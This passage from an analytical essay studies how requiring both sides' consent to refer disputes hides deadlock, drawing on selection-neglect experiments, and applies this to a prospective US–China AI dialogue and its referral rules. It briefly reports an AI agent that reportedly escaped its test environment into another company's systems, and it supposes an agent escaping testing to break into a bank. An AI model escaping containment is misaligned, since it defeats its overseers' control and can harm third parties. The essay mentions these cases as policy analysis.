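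A voting rule can let members disagree with a proposal without blocking it. Under unanimity, a single vote against a proposal blocks it, whereas majority rule with a veto lets a member either vote no and risk being outvoted, or use the veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared the two rules in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* and found that groups combined their members' separate knowledge better under majority rule with a veto. The IJC's four-vote rule has some of the same advantage, because one doubtful American commissioner can vote no without stopping the other five.

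In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or vetoes the split. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) reports an experiment with three strengths of veto. Responders first stated the sure payment they would consider as good as having each veto. They cared about having a veto but not about its strength, while proposers feared the stronger vetoes. Proposers who act on that fear will make offers that nobody needs to veto, much as sponsors at the Security Council soften a draft before anyone votes.

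In all of these studies, the committee already has the question. Nunnari's model comes closest to gatekeeping because it varies the veto player's power over the agenda, but the committee still keeps dividing the dollar. Apparently no published experiment requires two sides to consent before a committee may consider their dispute. The veto experiments are therefore evidence about what happens after governments refer a question, and only indirect evidence that they would refuse to refer one.

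### What readers do with cases they can't see

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people at the University of Bonn's laboratory to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number, with 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150 equally likely. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if fewer than three were on that side. Everyone knew this rule and had passed a test on it.

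In one round the first number was 150, and people who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was 119. In a control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 for each missing number, the mean answer was 110.

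Over eight rounds, the 74 people in the main group made about half of the full error on average, but they differed a lot from each other. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers, using 224 people who did the task in three slightly different versions. Fifty-one (23 percent) took the visible numbers at face value, and about a third corrected for the missing ones. Most of the others were inconsistent but still leaned towards the error.

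Many participants apparently never thought of the missing numbers. Arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty. When Enke asked directly for the average of a set of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, leaving no selection to understand, and people ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before.

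A computer did the filtering in Enke's task, but in the investment game in *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023), other people do it, using information that the reader of the record doesn't have. This is closer to what governments do. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 and pays €3.40 if the project succeeds. Players see one die and a record of earlier projects, but the record includes only projects that someone else funded after seeing a different die.

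Suppose a player sees a 6. The true chance of success is 15 percent, which is too low to justify investing. But if the others invest whenever their own die shows 6 or more, about 30 percent of the recorded projects with that 6 will have succeeded, just enough to make investing look worthwhile.

Barron and colleagues ran the game with 192 people in Berlin, 48 in each version. Players who saw the results of every project, funded or not, were willing to invest for 28 percent of the possible dice values by the last five rounds. Those who saw only funded projects were willing to do so for 36 percent. The figure rose to about 42 percent when a computer that could see all three dice and funded only winners replaced one of the three players in each group.

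Governments that are better at guessing which disputes would split their commissioners therefore leave a more misleading docket for readers who take it at face value.

The error disappeared when everyone in a group saw the same die, because the reader could then also see what the people who built the record had filtered it on. This supports grading disputes by severity. If governments filter only on severity, the severe disputes they referred are a fair guide to the severe ones they didn't.

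In a second experiment, 1,000 people online made the investment choice once and also chose whether to take lotteries with known odds. Barron and colleagues used the lottery choices to infer what odds each person had assumed for the investment. In the main version, 47 percent behaved exactly as if the record were a fair sample, and about 80 percent erred at least partly in that direction. Only 3 percent behaved exactly as the correct odds would imply.

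People may also withhold cases to mislead, though in theory this shouldn't work. Suppose sellers know their product's quality, from 1 to 5, and can reveal it truthfully or stay silent. If buyers assume silence means an average product, sellers with a 4 or 5 reveal it. Silence then means a 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 reveal it too, and so on until only those with a 1 stay silent.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average.

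A government that declines to refer a question usually wants to protect its dam or its mines, and if this makes the commission's tie rate look better, that is a by-product. Commissioners who describe their own record to a legislature are more like the senders in the experiments.

### When a reminder is enough

Enke also tried a one-line hint on the screen, telling people to pay attention to the numbers they weren't seeing. It reduced the average error from 50 to 30 percent of the maximum, and the median from 50 to 10 percent. People also neglected the missing numbers less when the sums were easier, with every number a 70 or a 130, than when the high numbers included awkward ones like 104 and 148. The missing number was a 70 in both cases. People who had first practiced on six similar problems, and learned the true answer to each, made errors as large as everyone else's.

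Barron and colleagues had less success with reminders. Neither leading questions nor a second table that drew attention to the projects missing from the record made people less naive. Using two dice instead of three helped, but moved the average choice only about a quarter of the way from the face-value reading to the correct one.

The difference probably arose because Enke's participants could fix the problem as soon as they noticed it, by filling in a 70. With three dice, people who notice that projects are missing still don't know the real odds. A commission's docket is even harder to correct, because nobody knows how many disputes are missing or how many of them would have ended in ties. A warning in a briefing paper could make officials distrust a low tie rate without helping them judge how far to adjust it. They might overcorrect and count disputes that diplomats settled by letter as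 hidden deadlocks.

### Would professionals do better?

Treaty designers have months, advisers, and access to diplomatic files. The best evidence on experts comes from finance, where companies tend to advertise their better mutual funds. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. In one experiment, both financial professionals and novice investors treated advertised results as representative unless the advertisement made the selection plain. In another, involving a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error, although individual skill at statistical reasoning also mattered.

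Financial professionals presumably know that companies don't advertise their failures. Koehler and Mercer, whose explanation is close to Enke's, think people understand selection well enough but tend to ignore the set from which the visible cases came. If that's right, expertise about rivers or treaties won't by itself do much to prevent this mistake.

Extra time may not help much. Enke found that slower participants made smaller errors, but the relationship was weak. The problem took 48 seconds on average, and the relationship, taken at face value, implies that a person would need about four more minutes to go from the full error to none. Advisers may not help much either if they have all read the same docket. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the answers of two other people who had received the same filtered information, and mostly kept their own answers.

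Other sources are more promising. Some of Barron and colleagues' players had only the record, with no description of how the dice determined success. They overinvested even more than the players who had the description, so independent information reduced the error but did not remove it. A foreign ministry's archive should reduce it further, because it may contain the refusals themselves. Some experts on the IJC, such as Macfarlane and Clamen, have also noticed the problem unprompted.

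Professionals are probably worse off in the feedback they get. Someone who helps to design an equal-seat commission may do it once in a career and retire before the first serious dispute, and so never get the repeated feedback that might have made Jin and colleagues' receivers more sceptical.

The experiments also give people a record and pay them to use it, whereas governments may give little attention to tie rates. If neither side will accept being outvoted, they will choose equal seats regardless of the record. The error would then affect what the two sides expect the new body to achieve more than it affects their choice of seats.

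### An experiment on referral itself

Unlike archival researchers, experimenters could send the withheld disputes to a committee anyway. Pairs of players would act as governments and receive a mixture of mild and severe disputes. The severe ones could use the payoffs from the earlier dam example. Each side would pay the same number of committee members. Under one rule, the committee could consider a dispute only if both players consented. Under another, either player could refer it alone. Under a third, every dispute would go to the committee automatically.

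Committees would later also decide the unreferred disputes, without affecting the governments' pay, so the experimenter could count the ties missing from the record. If joint consent cut the recorded tie rate from 18.7 to 3.7 percent, as in the earlier example with 100 disputes, about 70 independent decisions under each rule would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

A second group would then see only the referred disputes and earn money for predicting how often the committees tied on the rest. Some could be officials who negotiate treaties, whose predictions would be better evidence about treaty designers than any evidence from mutual funds.

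## What this means for a US–China body on AI

As of December 2026, the United States and China have a government dialogue on AI, which held its first session in September, and an agreement to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither is an equal-seat commission. The published terms for the two run to a few sentences and include no seats, votes or permanent staff. Without votes there can be no ties, so recorded deadlock will be zero however badly the talks go. To judge the dialogue, an outsider has to know what each side wanted to discuss and what happened to those requests.

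### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round never got onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to staffing. The American side was run by generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council, who lacked both technical expertise in advanced models and authority over them. If that's right, the talks stopped for more than two years without either government refusing anything, so a long silence isn't by itself a sign of deadlock.

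Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society wrote its briefing, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the plan in interviews, describing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He said talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, but they started after about four months.

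Even what the presidents discussed in May is uncertain. Fudan University quotes the US trade representative as saying that controls on chip exports were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject "didn't come up" and later said it "did come up". A researcher would have to reconcile these three American accounts and then obtain a Chinese one.

The reports before the September talks also conflicted. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by a Washington think tank before the meeting, mentions a recent report that the AI discussion would not take place. But China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That setting may explain some of the confusion, since one official could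 call the session an AI dialogue and another could call it trade talks.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House list has the same two items in different words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology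 "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list calls it AI throughout.

On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in Chinese that US Treasury Secretary Bessent had said work had begun on a new round of AI talks and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). Six days later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

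Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AsiaOne quotes no written text and no Chinese official. The Center for American Progress notes that Xi had said in a speech earlier in the year that AI should be "always under human control", but that is a more general aim. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

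AsiaOne's report mentions no separate session in Shenzhen of the AI dialogue. If officials held none before 1 December, they missed the date on both lists. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who has raised what

Official statements and state media show more topics than the two September lists do.

| Question | American side | Chinese side | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
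| Warnings about incidents | Agreed | Agreed | A channel, with no published thresholds |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent's main topic since May | Xi called for joint action against misuse | Nothing specific |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement | General call for human control | No details from either side |
| Limits on dangerous models | Bessent rejected a pause | State television wanted American companies to face the rules first | None |
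| Chip export controls | Conflicting accounts in May | Complains about them | None on AI |
| Copying of American models | Complains about it | Objects to proposed sanctions | None |

The two sides may have discussed a topic without disclosing it, or left it for another channel, so a blank result doesn't show that anyone refused.

The Americans seem to have supplied most of the proposals. Just before the September talks, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so this criticism comes from a fairly well-placed Chinese observer. The side that writes the proposals has some control over the agenda even without a veto, because it chooses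 what the other side reacts to.

Beijing may have been more active in private, as the Chinese navy said it had been before the maritime talks of 2020. The state broadcaster, China Central Television, did publish a post with two conditions for discussing AI with the United States, according to the Center for American Progress. The talks should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first show that any rules work on its own companies.

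Whether a government agrees to refer a question can depend on who proposed it. In the newsletter on Chinese policy, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but warns that China wouldn't accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". China might therefore refuse an American proposal on a subject it would have been willing to raise itself. Anyone who later counts refusals should record who wrote each proposal.

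The choice of early topics will also make the body's record look better than it is. Xiao thinks systemic risks, such as those to children and jobs, may be the least sensitive topics and the easiest place to show goodwill. Starting there is sensible diplomacy, but it could soon produce a long list of agreements on protecting children online. That list would be nearly useless for predicting what the two countries would do about a cyberattack on a power grid.

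### The precedents that planners cite

Four of these documents propose or discuss how to build a joint arrangement on AI, and none argues from the absence of tied votes on an equal-seat commission. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the maritime talks and the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an earlier forum for senior officials from both governments. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, draw on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices through which governments exchange notices about weapons. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" but admits that such phones have a mixed history between the two countries. Asia Society draws its lesson from the failure in Geneva.

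So the people planning a US–China body could mistake a low tie rate for proof that a body can handle hard disputes, though nobody has shown that they have. Four public documents are a small sample, and officials may use different precedents in private.

The maritime talks do have two equal sides, but Godek and Elmgren cite them because they have lasted, and they think a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both governments. This argument has its own selection problem. The talks are available as a model because they survived, with a gap of about twenty months after 2022. Testing whether a narrow scope helped would also require looking at narrow arrangements that failed. Elmgren and Koh describe one, the telephone link between the two defence ministries. Its remit is very narrow, yet China left it dormant during the quarrel over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan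 in 2022 and again during the "balloon incident" of 2023.

### The case for staying narrow

Godek, Elmgren and Koh write for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In their proposed dialogue, the two sides would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry.

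Elmgren and Koh explain why they want so little in the notification channel. It would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would make enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run it because military channels are the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. Officials would also use it between emergencies, so that they know that it works and who will answer.

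The existing channels give them good reason to worry about that. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

The two governments don't need to agree about much for a channel like this to work. If a system in one country malfunctions and starts attacking hospitals in both, each loses by waiting, as with the polluted lake in the earlier river examples. Elmgren and Koh think Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has done before, and that the best protection is for both sides to feel about equally exposed. They see signs of this in the American executive order on advanced models and in China's addition of AI security incidents to its national emergency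 plan.

Keeping the body's work narrow may also suit what the two bureaucracies can manage. Asia Society argues that neither government has one institution that can test advanced models, weigh national security against commercial interests, negotiate abroad and get a decision from the top. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main source of testing expertise, but it can't control whether a company releases a model. Bessent has the president's trust but only a small staff. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries and the security services. These institutional limits are a serious rival explanation for unanswered questions. An American proposal could go unanswered in Beijing for a year because no office there has the authority to reply.

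### What a narrow channel leaves out

Elmgren and Koh would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms and keep arguments over attribution and AI governance out of the channel. This helps prevent the two sides from using the channel to accuse each other. The Joint Water Committee offers some support for this approach, since its Israeli and Palestinian members resumed work in 2017 only after removing settlement projects from the agenda.

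But attribution often comes last. Xiao warns that a technical failure could look like deliberate hostility, and that governments might have little time to tell the difference. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese bank. If Beijing decides within an hour that Washington ordered the break-in, the matter leaves the channel just when a technical explanation would be most useful. A government could even attribute an incident quickly to avoid discussing it. It would be safer to accept any notice sent before a government has formally attributed the incident, and to keep exchanging technical facts afterwards, whatever diplomats are saying elsewhere.

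The larger omission is the question of whether to slow the development of the most capable models. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to cover the risk that people lose control of such models and ways to "pace the frontier". It cited a letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies calling for international efforts of that kind. On 8 September, Bessent had dismissed a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

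He may well be right about what China would do. But when one government predicts the other's answer instead of asking, a question can go unreferred without anyone refusing it. The Center for American Progress advised the United States to ask whether China was open to ways of pacing development, and saw a possible opening in a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. If both governments prefer to race, they agree, and there is no hidden deadlock. But an outsider can't tell whether they agree or are deadlocked until one of them asks.

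How much to leave out depends partly on how bad the omitted questions could get. In an invented example, a narrow body works 90 percent of the time and prevents harm worth 10 a year when it does, for an expected benefit of 9. A broad body works only 60 percent of the time because of quarrels over its agenda. It prevents the same 10 and also has a chance *p* of settling a contested question worth 40, so its expected benefit is

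0.6 × (10 + 40*p*)

The broad body does better if *p* is above 12.5 percent. If the contested question is worth 400, *p* only has to be above 1.25 percent. People who think a loss of control would be a catastrophe should therefore accept much more interruption than people who mainly worry about fraud and deepfakes, even if they agree about how governments behave.

Two separate bodies would work better than either one in this example, provided that a quarrel in one didn't close the other. That condition is hard to meet. In 2022, China cancelled several military talks at once over Taiwan. Keeping topics off an agenda prevents fights over that agenda, but it does little to stop a government from cancelling talks to show displeasure. Still, separating the incident channel from the political dialogue has little downside and could sometimes help.

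The events of November are mildly encouraging on this. Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, but the presidents still met on Thursday and talked about AI.

### Forty matters in a year

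Suppose the two governments create an equal-seat body. In its first year, one government or the other raises 40 matters. The governments jointly refer 22 to the body, refuse to refer 12, and still haven't answered the other 6 a year after receiving them. The members tie on one of the 22 and jointly answer the other 21.

The tie rate is 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent. But 19 of the 40 matters (12 refused, 6 pending and 1 tied), or 47.5 percent, have no joint answer. Both figures are correct, though a press release would probably use the lower one.

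Grading the matters by severity makes the difference clearer.

| | Raised | Referred | Tied | Refused | Pending | No joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 (24%) |
| Severe | 15 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 13 (87%) |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 19 (47.5%) |

In this invented record, the body handles mild matters quite well but is nearly useless for severe ones. Splitting the same totals differently between the rows could reverse that.

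The 47.5 percent isn't a rate of hidden deadlock either. Trade negotiators might have settled five of the refused matters on their own, which would leave 14 of the 40, or 35 percent, without a joint answer from anyone. Some of the pending requests may have been too vague to answer. The 40 also exclude matters that nobody raised, and pacing might likewise go unraised.

Suppose the body adopts a rule that any request without a reply after six months goes to the members automatically. The members receive the 6 pending matters, answer 4 and tie on 2. Ties rise to 3 in 28, or 10.7 percent, while the share of matters without a joint answer falls to 15 in 40, or 37.5 percent. The tie rate more than doubles even though the body resolves four more disputes, so a designer who tried to keep that rate low would reject the better rule.

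### Six ways to let a question in

The earlier cases offer some evidence for most of the possible referral rules, though none of it comes from AI.

| Rule | What happened elsewhere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint consent | Eleven years before the Elk–Kootenay reference | Either side can keep a question out |
| Unilateral referral | More trade complaints after 1995; Pakistan got past India's objection in 2010 | The other side may stop attending |
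| Automatic trigger | Halibut limits agreed at all but two of 95 annual meetings | Somebody has to detect or measure the trigger |
| Secretariat's initiative | The IJC suggested a reference on invasive species, and the governments declined | Governments can ignore the staff |
| Silence as consent | No direct test, though 143 Palestinian water projects sat pending without a deadline | Hasty or blanket refusals |
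| Register of refusals | No direct test; 102 public attempts to fill the WTO's appeals court all failed | Embarrassment and propaganda |

Joint consent is the natural starting point for two rivals and appears to be how the AI dialogue works now. It is easy to set up and gives neither side a reason to walk out. It also lets each side attach conditions to a topic and decide whether the other has met them. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already gone a long way towards meeting Chinese state television's demand about American companies, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Even if that is right, joint consent allows Beijing to disagree and hold up the discussion.

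A right for one side to refer a question alone could be useful even if it were much weaker than the one Pakistan used. Pakistan could take India before judges whose decisions are binding, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that for AI. Each might accept a rule that lets either side put an item on the agenda and requires the other to answer in writing, even if the answer is only "we decline to discuss this". The answer would bind nobody, so the other side would have less reason to leave the body. If the other side did refuse, there would be a dated record of it, which was missing when Bessent predicted China's position.

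A fixed date is the easiest automatic trigger to agree on and the hardest to dispute. If the two sides schedule four meetings a year with a standing item on new risks, neither has to ask for a meeting or propose the topic. Fixed dates work best when failing to agree has consequences, as in a fishery, where boats need a catch limit. In a dialogue without such consequences, the two sides can meet on schedule and say nothing of substance.

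An incident is a better reason to meet but a worse trigger, because someone has to declare that one has happened. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the new channel. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, which still leaves plenty to argue about. An incident trigger also depends on governments hearing from their own companies, and Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. One solution is to let public disclosure count. Xiao recounts that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that a Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped to contain it. Both governments could have read about it. If any publicly disclosed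 escape went on the next agenda, neither government would have to admit to one first.

A compute threshold would require a discussion or a notice whenever a developer trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. It is attractive because it's a number. But each side would have to know what happens inside the other's data centres, and the number would need frequent revision because better engineering lets developers get the same capability from less computing. A threshold based on what models can do would need revising less often. The American executive order of June 2026 has one for cyber capabilities, but a joint body couldn't use it because both sides would need to see the benchmark, which Asia Society reports is classified in case it reveals too much about offensive and defensive operations.

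A secretariat with the power to raise questions itself would most directly address a problem that neither government wants to mention, but it would also be the hardest remedy to build. Its staff would need independence, and the recent history of CAISI isn't promising. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publication of its model evaluations. A scientist who could lose a job at home for an awkward finding would need courage to present one to a foreign government. Independence wouldn't guarantee agreement. The IJC's commissioners took up the selenium study on their own initiative and then fought over it for six years.

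Silence should count as consent only to putting the question on the agenda. If it counted as consent to a limit on Chinese or American models, each government would have an official refuse every request the day it arrived. Some governments will let a discussion happen, and those that object will have to say so. In the example of the 40 matters, even if the deadline turned all six pending requests into refusals, the share without an answer would stay at 47.5 percent, but the record would show who had refused and when. The right deadline depends on the subject. The water committee took more than a year to approve many ordinary projects, but that is a long time to wait for a reply about a model that may no longer be in use. Ninety days, with one extension on request, seems a reasonable first guess.

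The shared register is the easiest of the six to set up. Each entry would give the date, the subject, who asked, how the other side answered, and whether another channel took the matter over. Anyone could use these entries to calculate the four measures proposed earlier. A register wouldn't change a government's mind, but it could keep current and future officials on both sides from assuming that an empty docket means they agree.

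Fixed dates, a limited right to put items on the agenda, a deadline for replies and a register seem to offer a US–China body the most benefit for the effort, since none needs a judge or a large staff. Anything that produces a commitment could still require both governments' consent.

### Secrecy, nuisance referrals and walkouts

An incident report can expose a weakness in a model that the other side could exploit, and a list of refused topics may show what a government worries about most. Neither government will agree to publish everything, but they may not need to. The American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since 2024, Asia Society reports, yet the methods behind the resulting safeguards are reaching other companies. The full register could likewise stay confidential while the two governments publish yearly totals by broad subject.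 These should show refusals and pending requests beside the ties, because participants in Enke's experiments easily forgot about numbers they couldn't see.

Confidentiality tempts each government to leak the other's refusals and keep its own secret. They could agree that a leak by one side frees the other to publish the whole entry, including the original request. They should also expect to disagree about how to word an entry. The two governments couldn't publish the same name for the technology in September, so they may have to file separate descriptions of each request.

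A right to put items on the agenda invites nuisance referrals. China could fill every meeting with chip controls, and the United States could fill every meeting with accusations that Chinese companies copy its models. The Center for American Progress worried that these two complaints would crowd out discussion of loss of control even without such a right. A cap on items would force each government to set some priorities. If each side had five items per meeting and repeated items counted, a government could still complain about chips every quarter, but the complaint would take up one of its five places each time. The cap should apply to nuisances and serious grievances alike, because a government that could reject items as frivolous would have its veto back.

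The rules cannot force a delegation to attend, but they can make absence visible by fixing the dates in advance and recording missed sessions with the reason given. They can also keep some contact going without a meeting. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. A weekly test message would be a useful addition, because an unanswered test would show that a line isn't working before a crisis rather than during one, as happened when American officials called Beijing in 1999 and 2001.

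Quiet abandonment is a greater danger to a voluntary dialogue than formal withdrawal. A clause requiring six months' notice would do no harm, but India stopped cooperating on the Indus without formally ending its treaty, and the Geneva talks on AI lapsed without notice. The terms of return may matter more. A government that has walked out can ask for a shorter agenda as a condition of returning, and the side that wants the talks more will be inclined to agree. Requests that were pending when a government left should still be pending when it returns, with their deadlines still running.
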